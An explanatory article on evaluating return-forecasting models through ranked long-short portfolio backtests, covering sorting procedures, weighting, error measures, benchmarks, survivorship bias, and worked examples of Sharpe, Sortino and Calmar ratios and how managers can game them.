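# Judging return forecasts by the portfolios built on them, and why backtests mislead

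## From return forecasts to a ranked portfolio

A return forecast predicts an asset's percentage gain or loss over a set future period, such as a 2 percent gain for a share next month. Investment firms and academic researchers use statistical models to forecast returns for hundreds or thousands of shares at a time. Researchers can judge these forecasts in broadly two ways. They can compare the forecasts with the returns that followed and measure the errors, or they can build a portfolio (a collection of holdings) based on the forecasts and calculate how much money it would have made. Simulating a portfolio in this way on past data is called a backtest.

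The two verdicts often differ, and either can mislead. Most of the reasons lie in the steps between the forecast and the profit.

### The procedure

Those steps are older than machine learning. Finance researchers have long sorted shares by some characteristic, such as company size or past return, and compared how the resulting groups performed. Sorting by a model's forecast is the same method, with the forecast as the characteristic. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* (2018), a statistical study of the method, calls it "an important tool of modern empirical finance".

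Hillert (2024), in *Methods in empirical asset pricing*, describes the usual procedure. At the end of each month, the investor ranks all the available shares by forecast return and divides them into five or ten groups of equal size. A long-only investor buys just the top group. A long-short investor also sells the bottom group short, which means borrowing those shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them, at a profit if the price has fallen. The money from the short sales pays for the purchases, so in theory the position needs no capital of its own, although in practice a broker will want collateral. The investor holds the positions for a month, closes them, records the return, and starts again with new forecasts. Twenty years of this produces 240 monthly returns, the track record used to calculate every later performance measure.

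In Hillert's example, the investor ranks shares at the end of one month, using only returns up to the month before, and holds them during the month after. An investor could have done this at the time. A backtest that uses information from after the ranking date suffers from look-ahead bias, and no investor could have earned its profits.

Always sorting shares into ten groups is a convention. Ten groups give more extreme picks than five, but each holds fewer shares, so its average return is noisier. *Characteristic-Sorted Portfolios* derives the best number of groups mathematically and finds that it changes with the number of shares on each date and grows with the length of the data.

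### Ten stocks on one date

Take ten stocks, A to J, already in order of their forecasts. The last column belongs to an experiment further on.

| Stock | Forecast (%) | Realised return (%) | Forecast plus five points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3 | 7.0 |
| B | 1.6 | -1 | 6.6 |
| C | 1.2 | 2 | 6.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | 5.9 |
| E | 0.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| F | 0.4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| G | 0.1 | -1 | 5.1 |
| H | -0.2 | 1 | 4.8 |
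| I | -0.6 | -2 | 4.4 |
| J | -1.0 | -3 | 4.0 |

With five groups, the investor buys A and B and shorts I and J. A and B return 3 and -1 percent, an average of 1.0 percent. I and J return -2 and -3 percent, an average of -2.5 percent, so shorting them gains 2.5 percent. The long-short return, or spread, is 1.0 minus -2.5, which is 3.5 percent.

An investor with no model could have put a tenth of the money into each stock and earned 0.2 percent. This equal holding is the benchmark the strategy has to beat. The long-only portfolio beats it by 0.8 points because A and B did better than the average stock. The other 2.7 points of the 3.5-point spread come from I and J doing worse than average. Anyone who cannot sell short, which includes most private investors and many funds, could have earned only 0.8 points more than the benchmark, less than a quarter of the spread.

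The six stocks in the middle have no effect on the spread, so the model's mistake in ranking F sixth, when F returned 2 percent, did not reduce the spread.

### Weights and scale

The example gave A and B equal weight. The common alternative is to weight each stock by its market value, the share price times the number of shares, as most market indexes do. With the same forecasts and picks, the value-weighted pair returns 2.6 percent if A is worth nine times as much as B, but loses 0.6 percent if B is worth nine times as much as A.

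Value weights can also introduce a small error if they use market values from the end of the holding period instead of the start. In Hillert's example, three stocks initially worth 100, 50 and 10 return 20, 10 and 0 percent. The portfolio returns 15.63 percent with starting values, but appears to return 15.95 percent with ending values because the stocks that rose most get more weight.

On real data, the choice of weights largely determines how much small companies count. *Non-Standard Errors in Portfolio Sorts* (Walter, Weber and Weiss, 2022) studies American shares from 1968 to 2021. On average, half of the stocks were below the 20th percentile of company size on the New York Stock Exchange, yet together they made up only a small fraction of total market value. An equal-weighted portfolio can therefore consist largely of companies that a big investor could hardly buy in quantity.

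Weighting was one of 14 routine decisions in that study. Others included the number of groups, how often to rebalance, and whether to leave out banks or very cheap shares. The researchers ran every combination for 40 characteristics known from earlier research, more than two million backtests in all. The average long-short return was 0.37 percent a month. For a given characteristic, the return varied across procedures with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, slightly more than the ordinary statistical uncertainty of 0.14. The sign of the return was much more stable than its size, since 98 percent of the combinations gave a positive return. This gives some reassurance that an effect exists, but if one team's model earns 0.5 percent a month and another's earns 0.4 percent, the gap may come from differences in how they built the portfolios.

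A long-short return also depends on how the positions are scaled. The 3.5 percent return is based on one dollar of purchases and one dollar of short sales for each dollar of capital. Many investors would count that as two dollars of positions and scale each side to one half, which halves the reported return to 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 percent without any change to the model.

The Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns, does not depend on the scale of the position. Excess return is the return above a riskless rate, such as the Treasury bill rate, but a long-short position that finances itself has no such rate to subtract. Suppose the spread is 3.5 percent in the first month, -1.0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 2.29 and the monthly ratio is 0.44. At half scale, the returns are 1.75, -0.5 and 0.25,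 with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.15 and the same ratio of 0.44. William Sharpe, the economist for whom the ratio is named, shows in his lecture slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement* that scaling a long-short position multiplies its mean and standard deviation by the same number, which cancels in the ratio.

A portfolio's weights drift over time because holdings that rise become a larger share of the whole. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (Edén Wallberg and Karolin, 2026) follows an investor who put 60 percent into an American share fund and 40 percent into a bond fund in 2005 and never touched them. By 2025 the split was 86 to 14, and the portfolio's annual volatility was 11 percent, against 8 percent for a version that kept the original weights. Restoring the weights, called rebalancing, costs money, and how often to do it is another decision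 that can change a result. To isolate that effect, *Which Portfolios?* (2026) compares two portfolios that start with the same stocks and weights, one left to drift and the other rebalanced every day.

### A forecast that is five points too high

The last column of the table adds five percentage points to every forecast. The forecast for even the lowest-ranked stock is then a gain of 4 percent in a month, when the average stock actually gains 0.2 percent.

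The usual measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the forecasts and the realised returns. It is 1.99 for the original forecasts and 29.99, about fifteen times as large, for the inflated ones. But both sets of forecasts produce the same portfolio, with A and B at the top, I and J at the bottom, and a spread of 3.5 percent.

Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The original forecasts are too high by 0.3 points on average, so their mean squared error is 0.09 plus 1.90. The inflated forecasts are too high by 5.3 points on average, so theirs is 28.09 plus 1.90. Only the first term grows, because the inflation adds the same 5 points to every stock's forecast, which leaves the order of the stocks unchanged.

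Researchers often restate squared error as an out-of-sample R², which compares the model with a naive forecast on data that played no part in building the model:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of the naive forecast's squared errors)

A value of zero means the model did no better than the naive forecast, and a negative value means it did worse. If the naive forecast is a return of zero for every stock, the original forecasts score 1 − 19.94/34, or 0.41, and the inflated ones score −7.82. By this measure an investor should prefer the naive forecast to the inflated model, even though the naive forecast ranks no stock above another and so gives no basis for choosing a portfolio.

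The choice of naive forecast matters too. A common one is the asset's own past average return, which is surprisingly hard to beat. Edén Wallberg and Karolin recount a dispute over it. Goyal and Welch found that a long list of popular predictors failed to beat this average out of sample, and Campbell and Thompson then found that the same predictors did beat it under weak restrictions.

The information coefficient, the correlation across assets between forecasts and realised returns on one date, is a measure closer to what a ranked portfolio needs. Researchers often compute it on ranks, so that one extreme return cannot dominate, and then average it over all dates. For the ten stocks, the rank version is 0.65 with or without the five points. Random orderings of ten stocks would give coefficients that average zero with a standard deviation of a third, so one date with ten stocks is weak evidence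 of forecasting skill. The coefficient also doesn't determine what a portfolio will earn, because it counts all ten stocks equally, including F, while the spread depends on only four.

Real models can show the same split in milder form. *When Reasoning Fails* (Sodha, 2025) compares language models with ridge regression, a simple linear method, at forecasting next-day returns on Indian shares. It reports slightly lower squared errors for the language models but no better ranking. The draft contradicts itself about how often the squared error improved, so it is more an illustration than evidence. In other work the two kinds of measure move together. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) constrains a neural network to make its forecasts through an estimate of what stock analysts believe. The out-of-sample R² for annual returns was 10.46 percent, against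 7.63 percent for a standard network. As the constraint was tightened, the Sharpe ratio of the long-short portfolio rose from 1.10 to 1.44.

### The early case for profit

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, studied this problem in a different market. They asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts when the usual error measures suggest that a naive model would do about as well. They argued that these measures may have little to do with what the buyer of a forecast earns. When they computed profits directly, they found only very weak relationships between the error measures and the value of a forecast.

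*Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts* (Dorfman and McIntosh, 1997) gives more detail on the forecasts, which were of Treasury bill interest rates. Their profits had no significant correlation with root mean squared error, and the correlation was often positive, meaning that larger errors went with larger profits. Profits did correlate with directional accuracy, the share of cases in which a forecast correctly predicted up or down. In a teaching exercise from The Economics Network, one forecast has a mean squared error of 11 but no detectable skill at predicting the sign of a series, while another has a mean squared error of 44,558 and easily passes the test for such skill.

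Leitch and Tanner's traders bet on the movement of a single series, and the outcome of such a bet depends almost entirely on direction. Direction need not matter as much for other portfolios. Suppose a trader applies the same rule to the ten stocks, buying each stock with a positive forecast, shorting each one with a negative forecast, and putting a tenth of the money into each position. With the original forecasts, the trader earns 1.0 percent. The inflated forecasts are all positive, so the trader buys all ten stocks and earns 0.2 percent, the same as the benchmark, even though the same error did no harm to the ranked portfolio.

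So whether an error costs the investor money depends on how they use the forecast. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) formalises this point. Squared error penalises a forecast equally for being too high or too low, and it ignores both how the forecast becomes a decision and what that decision costs to carry out. The paper does not reject such measures, but it holds that they measure something other than what an investor wants to know.

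Directional accuracy is also incomplete, because it counts a correct call on a tiny move the same as a correct call on a crash. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a trader in corn and soybean futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a crop at a later date. They used actual daily prices from 1988 and artificial forecasts that were right a chosen share of the time, and repeated the year 5,000 times at each level of accuracy. For a trader who hardly minded risk, forecasts that were right 55 percent of the time were worth about minus $1,700 a year per contract in corn and about plus $6,400 in soybeans, after costs. Soybeans offered more potential profit that year, with perfect foresight worth more than three times as much as in corn.

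Profit is also an imperfect measure of a forecast, because it depends on the trading rule as well. One remedy is to use the same rule for every forecast. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) tests large general-purpose forecasting models on stock returns and reports both forecast errors and portfolio results. It builds every model's portfolio in the same way, so a difference in profit between two models at least cannot come from how their portfolios were built.

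### What makes a benchmark fair

Even when the rule for building portfolios is fixed, a portfolio's return means little without a benchmark, and a poorly chosen benchmark can make almost any model look good. Holding every stock at equal weight is harder to beat than its simplicity suggests. *EWMA Principal Eigenportfolios of Equity Returns* (2026) cites the best-known result on this, by DeMiguel and colleagues, who found that the estimated portfolio strategies they evaluated did not consistently outperform equal weights out of sample.

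A fair benchmark draws on the same assets as the strategy. If a model picks among small companies and is compared with an index dominated by large ones, a good year for small companies will look like skill. A difference in weighting can also look like skill, even when the stocks are identical. Plyakha and colleagues, cited in the eigenportfolio paper, traced differences in performance between equal-weighted and value-weighted portfolios partly to their different exposures to common sources of risk.

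The forecasts and their benchmark must also cover the same dates. Share prices rise more often than they fall, so a model that calls the direction correctly 55 percent of the time may have learned only that. *When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) therefore subtracts the accuracy of a forecaster who always says "up" over the same periods. In the ten-stock example, the original forecasts get the direction right for six of the nine stocks that moved, while always saying "up" is right for five. If trading costs are deducted from the strategy's returns, they should also be deducted from the benchmark's, since the benchmark has to trade to keep its weights equal.

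Market exposure is harder to see. Some portfolios swing more than the market does, and in a rising market they will beat it with no skill in choosing shares. The standard check, which Hillert sets out, is a regression over all the months of the track record:

portfolio return − riskless rate = alpha + beta × (market return − riskless rate) + error

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain. Suppose a portfolio averages 1.2 percent a month above the riskless rate and the market averages 0.8 percent above it. If the portfolio's beta is 1.5, its market exposure accounts for 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 percent, so alpha is zero. An investor could have earned the same average return by borrowing 50 cents at the riskless rate for every dollar of their own and putting it all in the index. Researchers often add other common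 sources of return to the regression, such as the tendency of small companies' shares to move together, and each can reduce alpha further.

Long-short portfolios also need to be checked for market exposure, even though their purchases and short sales are equal in dollars. If the top-ranked stocks have a beta of 1.3 and the bottom-ranked stocks 0.8, the portfolio still has a beta of 0.5 and will profit from a rising market however good or bad the ranking is.

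Alpha can also mean the return forecast itself, which causes confusion. Edén Wallberg and Karolin, like much of the industry, use the word this way. A model can produce large alphas in this sense while the portfolio built on it has no alpha in the regression sense.

### Which data the model has seen

All of these comparisons assume that the model is tested on out-of-sample data, which the researcher did not use to build, tune or choose it. Results on in-sample data, which the researcher did use, are a poor guide to future performance because a flexible model can fit those data almost perfectly by fitting chance patterns. The strictest test is a live period, the time after the researcher has fixed the strategy.

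Out-of-sample data differ from live data because the researcher may already know something about them. A researcher who in 2026 sets aside the years 2015 to 2024 for testing already knows which kinds of shares did well in those years and has read papers about why. That knowledge can influence her choice of predictors even if she never trains the model on the test data. And if she tries six versions of the model on the test years and keeps the best, she has used those years to choose the model, so they are now in-sample even if her paper calls them out-of-sample.

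There are three usual ways to divide past from future in a backtest. Suppose the data run from 2000 to 2024. With a fixed window, the researcher fits the model once, for example on 2000 to 2014, and uses it unchanged for the remaining ten years. With a rolling window, she regularly refits it on the most recent data and drops the oldest. Sodha trained on 48 months, tested on the next one, then moved everything forward by a month. With an expanding window, she regularly refits the model but keeps all the data back to 2000, so the training set grows. Kim and colleagues used expanding windows on American data from 1994 to 2023.

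*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) explains that a short training window follows recent market conditions but contains a lot of noise, while a long one gives steadier estimates but may miss a change in how the market works. Its experiments train models on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months, and on the full history, and use an adaptive method to select among the models as time goes on. Selecting models this way is more honest than finding the best window at the end and reporting its results as though the investor had known to use it.

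### The stocks that disappeared

Carefully splitting the data by date does not help if the list of stocks was chosen with hindsight. Companies go bankrupt, merge, or are delisted. A researcher who tests a strategy on the price histories of companies that exist today has already excluded many of the failures, which is called survivorship bias.

Suppose that stock B, which the model ranked second and which lost 1 percent, later went bankrupt and is missing from the database. The top pair becomes A and C, which raises its return from 1.0 to 2.5 percent and the spread from 3.5 to 5.0. Missing stocks can also make a strategy look worse. If B survives and I and J are missing instead, the bottom pair becomes G and H, which together returned nothing, and the spread shrinks to 1.0. The backtest then leaves out what a long-short strategy gained by correctly shorting the failures, while the equal-weight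 benchmark rises from 0.2 to almost 0.9 percent.

Adding delisted companies back to the list is not enough, because a company's last return is often its worst and the most likely to be missing. When an exchange had removed a company for cause and the data gave no final return, Walter and colleagues followed an earlier study and entered a loss of 30 percent. If the exchange had removed B for cause that month and this loss had been entered, the top pair would have lost 13.5 percent instead of gaining 1.0 percent.

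A related fault arises when companies are added to the data. Compustat, a widely used database of company accounts, has often added firms with their full past records, which no investor could have looked up there at the time. In response, researchers commonly ignore a company until it has at least two years of earlier data. That rule affected about 12 percent of the yearly company records in the sample of Walter and colleagues.

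## Annualised return, Sharpe ratio and Calmar ratio worked out on one year of returns

Suppose that in a one-year backtest a portfolio's monthly returns, in percent, are

4, -2, 3, 1, -6, 5, 2, -1, 3, -4, 6, 1

and that the riskless rate is zero.

### From monthly returns to the three figures

The twelve monthly returns add up to an arithmetic annual return of 12 percent, an average of 1 percent a month. This sum applies to an investor who starts every month with the same amount, withdrawing profits and replacing losses. If the investor leaves the money alone, the returns compound. Multiplying 1.04 × 0.98 × 1.03 and so on through December gives 1.1187, a compound return of 11.87 percent.

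Twelve months of exactly 1 percent would have compounded to 12.68 percent. The portfolio returned 0.8 points less because its monthly returns varied, and a loss of 6 percent takes a gain of 6.4 percent to recover. The shortfall is roughly half the variance of annual returns, so it grows quickly as volatility rises.

For a record of any other length, the annualised return is (final value ÷ initial value)^(12 ÷ number of months) − 1. A gain of 60 percent over five years is 9.9 percent a year. The formula becomes misleading when the record is very short. Annualising January's 4 percent return on its own, for example, gives 60 percent.

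Volatility is the standard deviation of returns. The squared differences between each month's return and the 1 percent average add up to 146. Dividing by 11 (one less than the number of months, the usual correction when the average comes from the same data) gives 13.27, whose square root is 3.64 percent a month. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual volatility of 12.6 percent.

The Sharpe ratio is then 12 ÷ 12.6, or 0.95. With a riskless rate of 4 percent it would be 8 ÷ 12.6, or 0.63, so a paper that sets the rate to zero can greatly overstate a long-only portfolio's ratio. Sharpe introduced the measure in 1966 to compare mutual funds and called it the reward-to-variability ratio. In 1994 he revised the definition so that the investor subtracts the return of an appropriate benchmark, which need not be riskless.

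An investment of 100 dollars at the start of the year grows to 106.03 by the end of April, then shrinks to 99.67 in May, a fall of 6 percent. The next largest fall is 4 percent, in October, from 108.84 to 104.49. The maximum drawdown is therefore 6 percent. The Calmar ratio is the annualised return divided by the maximum drawdown, which gives 11.87 ÷ 6, or 1.98.

Strictly speaking, one year is too short for a Calmar ratio. Terry Young, who ran a firm called California Managed Accounts, introduced the ratio in the trade magazine *Futures* in 1991 and named it after the firm and its newsletter, California Managed Accounts Reports. He divided the average annual return over the last 36 months by the maximum drawdown over the same period, and updated the figure every month. Many later writers use the name for ratios calculated over a period of any length.

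### The same months in another order

Now move the four losing months together, so that the year runs 4, 3, 1, 5, -2, -6, -1, -4, 2, 3, 6, 1.

| Measure | Original order | Losses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic annual return | 12% | 12% |
| Compound return | 11.87% | 11.87% |
| Annual volatility | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum drawdown | 6.00% | 12.45% |
| Calmar ratio | 1.98 | 0.95 |

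Sums, products and standard deviations do not depend on order, so the first four rows stay the same. The drawdown does depend on it. The portfolio now climbs to 113.60 and falls for four months to 99.46, which more than doubles the drawdown and halves the Calmar ratio. (That it lands on the same 0.95 as the Sharpe ratio is a coincidence.)

Both investors finished the year with the same money. One was below an earlier peak for at most a few months at a time, while the other lost an eighth of the portfolio by August and was still below the April peak in December. That difference matters to an investor who might panic, or whose lender might demand repayment during the decline, but it matters less for judging the forecast if the order of the returns was luck.

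The maximum drawdown in both cases could easily have been luck. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated thousands of strategies with normally distributed, independent daily returns. When the true Sharpe ratio was 1, the median maximum drawdown over one year was 0.77 times the annual volatility, and one strategy in ten had a drawdown above 1.32 times the volatility. For a volatility of 12.6 percent, those figures are 9.7 and 16.6 percent. The original order of returns therefore had a smaller drawdown than a typical year, and the reordered one had a somewhat larger drawdown than typical, but not an unusual one.

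### How much one year can establish

The Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is an estimate from twelve numbers, and another twelve months from the same strategy would give a different one. The usual gauge of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it for several kinds of returns. If returns are independent of one another and come from the same normal distribution, then for T months

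standard error of the monthly Sharpe ratio = √((1 + ½ × SR²) ÷ T)

where SR is the monthly ratio. Here SR is 1 ÷ 3.64, or 0.274, and T is 12, so the standard error is 0.294. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives an annual standard error of 1.02, slightly larger than the estimate itself. Two standard errors either side of 0.95 run from about -1.1 to 3.0, a range that covers a ruinous strategy and a superb one.

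Daily data hardly help, because with 252 daily returns from the same year the standard error would be 1.00. More frequent observations improve the estimate of volatility, but most of the uncertainty is about the average return, and only more years of data reduce that. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is one divided by the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a ratio of 0.95 needs a record of about four and a half years before its estimate is two standard errors above zero.

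Telling two strategies apart takes even longer. If their returns are uncorrelated and their true Sharpe ratios are 1.0 and 0.5, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 32 years. Two models that rank the same shares will usually have correlated returns, so a researcher can detect a difference with less data by testing the monthly differences between them. Tables of results often print the two ratios without any test.

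Real returns are seldom normal, and a more general formula by Mertens allows for that. To the 1 + ½ × SR² in Lo's formula it adds two terms:

− SR × skewness + SR² × (kurtosis − 3) ÷ 4

Skewness is negative when the large surprises are mostly losses, and kurtosis exceeds 3 when extreme returns of either sign are more common than in a normal distribution. When the Sharpe ratio is positive, both make its estimate less certain. The twelve months here have a skewness of about -0.5, mainly because of May, and the standard error rises from 1.02 to about 1.08. Lopez de Prado (2017) points out that Mertens's result holds even when returns are not independent, as long as their statistical behaviour is stable over time. He concludes that even investors who care only about mean and variance have to take skewness and kurtosis into account when they estimate a Sharpe ratio.

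All these formulas assume that the researcher tested only one strategy. Picking the best of many strategies also inflates the estimate, and no standard error for a single strategy corrects for this.

### When the square root of 12 fails

Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to annualise it assumes that monthly returns are independent. Over twelve months, the average return grows by a factor of 12. If the months are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √12 and the ratio grows by 12 ÷ √12 = √12. Returns may instead be correlated with their own earlier values, which is called autocorrelation. If good months tend to follow good months, and bad months bad ones, annual returns vary more than they would under independence, and multiplying by √12 overstates the annual ratio.

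Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, set out Lo's correction. For q periods in a year, the right multiplier is

q ÷ √(q + 2 × [(q − 1)ρ₁ + (q − 2)ρ₂ + … + ρ₍q₋₁₎])

where ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring periods, ρ₂ the correlation between periods two apart, and so on. With every ρ at zero this is just √q. Suppose that neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.2 and the rest have none. The multiplier is 12 ÷ √(12 + 2 × 11 × 0.2), or 2.96 instead of 3.46, and the annual Sharpe ratio of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The daily rule, multiplying by the square root of 252, has the same weakness. A correlation of only 0.1 between neighbouring days makes it overstate the ratio by almost a tenth. Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect, and the ordinary rule then understates the ratio.

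The Sharpe ratio can reflect the order of returns if the researcher corrects for autocorrelation when annualising it. When the year's losses come in a row, the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.32, and correcting for that alone lowers the annual ratio to 0.76. In the original order, where gains and losses alternate, the correlation is -0.55, and the same correction gives no answer because it requires the square root of a negative number. Twelve months are too few to estimate autocorrelation.

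In Lo's examples, autocorrelation could overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65 percent, and correcting for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically.

Much of the autocorrelation in hedge fund returns probably comes from the way funds value illiquid assets. When an asset rarely trades, the fund has to estimate its price, often from old quotes, so a fall in value enters the reported returns over several months. Getmansky and her colleagues prefer this explanation because they judged others, such as changing expected returns and changing amounts of borrowing, unlikely to produce autocorrelation as strong as the data show.

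Suppose each reported return is the average of the true returns of this month and the previous two. Over a long record the average return hardly changes, but the variance falls to a third, so the Sharpe ratio rises by a factor of √3, or 73 percent. A fund with a true annual ratio of 0.95 would have a reported ratio of 1.65. This smoothing produces correlations of 0.67 between neighbouring months and 0.33 between months two apart, and using them in Lo's formula brings the ratio back down to 0.99. Smoothing also cuts the fund's measured beta by two thirds, so the fund looks almost independent of the market.

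Estimates for 908 hedge funds fit this account. Funds that traded bonds on a view of where prices were heading reported, on average, only 76 percent of a month's true return in that month. The 50 funds with the most smoothing reported between about half and two thirds. Funds trading American shares or futures showed little sign of smoothing.

A ranked portfolio of large, heavily traded shares should therefore suffer little from smoothing. But a closing price is the price of the last trade, which for some small companies' shares took place hours or days earlier, so an equal-weighted portfolio with many such shares can have unintentionally smoothed returns. Researchers can also introduce smoothing by recording a twelve-month return every month. Neighbouring observations then share eleven months of data, and the ordinary formulas for standard errors no longer apply.

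### Losses that have not happened yet

Several investment strategies earn a steady income until a rare event causes a large loss, much like selling earthquake insurance. The simplest is selling put options, which oblige the seller to buy shares at a fixed price even if the market price has fallen far below it. The seller collects a premium each month and usually pays out nothing.

A strategy could return 2 percent and 0 percent in alternate months for 59 months, and then lose 60 percent in the sixtieth. After three years, its average return is 1 percent a month, the monthly standard deviation is also about 1 percent, and the annual Sharpe ratio is 3.4. It has never had a losing month, so its maximum drawdown is zero and its Calmar ratio is infinite. After five years, the monthly returns add up to zero, so the Sharpe ratio is also zero, although the investor has lost more than a quarter of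 the original money.

Lo's standard error does not reveal the risk of a crash during the first three years, because it is calculated from the same calm months. Mertens's version does not reveal it either, because the skewness is not yet in the data. If the chance of such a crash is one in sixty each month, 55 percent of three-year backtests contain none.

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, describe a real case that looks similar. In 1998 Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, claimed to have the best Sharpe ratio in its industry. According to a press account cited in the paper, its manager promised gains of 1 to 2 percent a month unless markets fell very steeply. The fund appears to have earned its returns partly by selling puts on American share indexes. An art institute in Chicago lost nearly 43 million dollars in the fund.

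A forecasting model can end up with such a strategy even if nobody sells an option. If a developer trains the model on a period without a crisis and chooses settings by Sharpe ratio, the search favours any position that pays steadily in calm times. This is a reason to check the portfolio's holdings as well as its Sharpe ratio.

### Large gains that count as risk

A return far above the average raises the standard deviation just as one equally far below it does. A strategy whose monthly returns alternate between 3 percent and -1 percent for a year has an arithmetic return of 12 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 1.66. If one of the 3 percent months returned 23 percent instead, the annual return would rise to 32 percent, but the Sharpe ratio would fall to 1.38. No investor would prefer the first version, because the second does at least as well in every month.

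Goetzmann and his colleagues imagined an analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better over the coming year, buys that half and shorts the other. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never had a losing year and earned about 64 percent annually in a typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio was only 4.26 when money was spread equally across all the industries, and around 2.5 for some single industries. The size of the gain varied from year to year, and that variation counts as risk in the ratio.

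If a share-picking model has an annual Sharpe ratio of 5 in a backtest, its ratio is higher than that of an analyst who knew the future. The experiment allowed only one set of picks a year, so very frequent trading can legitimately produce a higher ratio than the analyst's. For a portfolio held for months, though, an error is the more likely explanation.

One remedy is the Sortino ratio, which replaces the standard deviation with a measure of losses alone. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) defines it as the average return divided by the square root of the average squared loss, with months of gains counted as zero losses. Annualised by √12, it is 1.59 for the original twelve months. In the example with one exceptional month, it rises from 4.9 to 13.1, as it should. However, it doesn't reveal the insurance seller's risk, because the seller has no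 losses until the crash.

Goulet Coulombe's main purpose is to apply these ratios directly to forecast errors, without building a portfolio. The "return" in each period is the benchmark's error measure minus the model's, so a positive number means the model forecast better. In forecasts of American economic growth one quarter ahead, several machine-learning models had lower average squared errors than a long-running survey of professional forecasters. But the professionals had much better Sortino ratios than most of the models, because they rarely failed badly. The ratios let a researcher check whether a forecast is reliably better, not just better on average, without choosing a trading rule.

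### Raising the ratio on purpose

A manager whose pay depends on the Sharpe ratio can exploit both weaknesses by selling call and put options. A call gives its buyer the gains above a fixed price, so a manager who sells calls on shares she owns collects a premium and gives up the largest gains, which did little for the ratio anyway. Selling puts earns her another premium but exposes her to rare large losses. Goetzmann and his colleagues derived the combination with the highest possible expected Sharpe ratio. It involves selling unequal amounts of calls and puts, with fixed prices some way from the current share price, and takes no forecasting skill.

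A manager can also raise her Sharpe ratio without options, by changing the size of her positions. Suppose her strategy has a true average return of 0.5 percent a month and a standard deviation of 3 percent, for an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.58, but luck brings her an average of 2 percent a month in the first half of the year. If she keeps her positions the same size and the second half turns out as expected, the year's ratio will be about 1.40. If she instead cuts every position to a third in July, the lucky months count for more in the record and the ratio rises to about 1.55, though her investors earn 13 percent instead of 15. After an unlucky start she would do the reverse and borrow to enlarge her positions, hoping that later months would outweigh the bad ones.

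*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (Ingersoll, Welch, Goetzmann and Spiegel, 2007) found that gaming could substantially change a range of popular measures, even when trading costs were high. Alpha from a regression on the market can also be gamed. *Performance maximization* (2011) derives the strategy that produces the most alpha for a given amount of risk, which is a variant of the familiar strategy of buying the benchmark and selling options on it.

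The 2007 paper also works out what a measure must look like if no uninformed trading can raise it. The result resembles an average of investors' utility over the return history, where utility rises with wealth but each further dollar adds less. For monthly returns, a riskless rate of zero and a risk aversion of 3, the measure is

−6 × ln(average of (1 + return)⁻²)

The answer is roughly the certain annual return that such an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. For the original twelve months it is 9.7 percent, about two points below the compound return. Over the full five years of the insurance strategy it is about -40 percent, because the single month at -60 percent outweighs all the others. Over the first three years, before the crash, it is almost 12 percent. A better formula can weigh a crash properly only if the crash is in the record. To detect the risk of one that isn't,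 an investor needs a longer history or a look at the positions.

### One fall decides the Calmar ratio

In the original list, May's loss alone sets the denominator of the Calmar ratio. If that loss had been 3 percent instead of 6, the largest drawdown would have been October's 4 percent, the compound return would have risen to 15.4 percent, and the Calmar ratio would have risen from 1.98 to 3.86. The Sharpe ratio would have risen less, from 0.95 to 1.36. The other losses don't affect the Calmar ratio's denominator as long as they stay smaller, and a year with three separate falls of 6 percent has the same maximum drawdown as a year with one.

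The ratio also depends on how long somebody has been watching. A maximum drawdown can only grow as the record gets longer, because a new fall either exceeds the old one or leaves it in place. Annualised return has no such tendency. Landolfi's simulations show the size of the effect for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1:

| Length of record | Median maximum drawdown (in annual volatilities) | Annual return divided by that drawdown |
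|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 2 years | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 years | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 5 years | 1.37 | 0.73 |

Although the strategy is identical in every row, a typical Calmar ratio falls by almost half as the record lengthens from one year to five. A new model with one year of results will therefore tend to look better than an old one with five, even if it is no better.

*Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) shows that, for returns that behave like a random walk with a steady drift, the expected maximum drawdown eventually grows with the logarithm of time if the average return is positive, with the square root of time if it is zero, and in direct proportion to time if it is negative. The paper uses these results to convert Calmar ratios between records of different lengths, much as the square root of 12 converts monthly Sharpe ratios to annual ones. Without such a conversion,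 portfolios should be compared over exactly the same dates, as CFA Institute's *Sculpting Investment Portfolios* (2013) advises. Young's fixed 36-month window keeps the lengths equal, but the ratio can jump in the month when an old crash drops out of the window.

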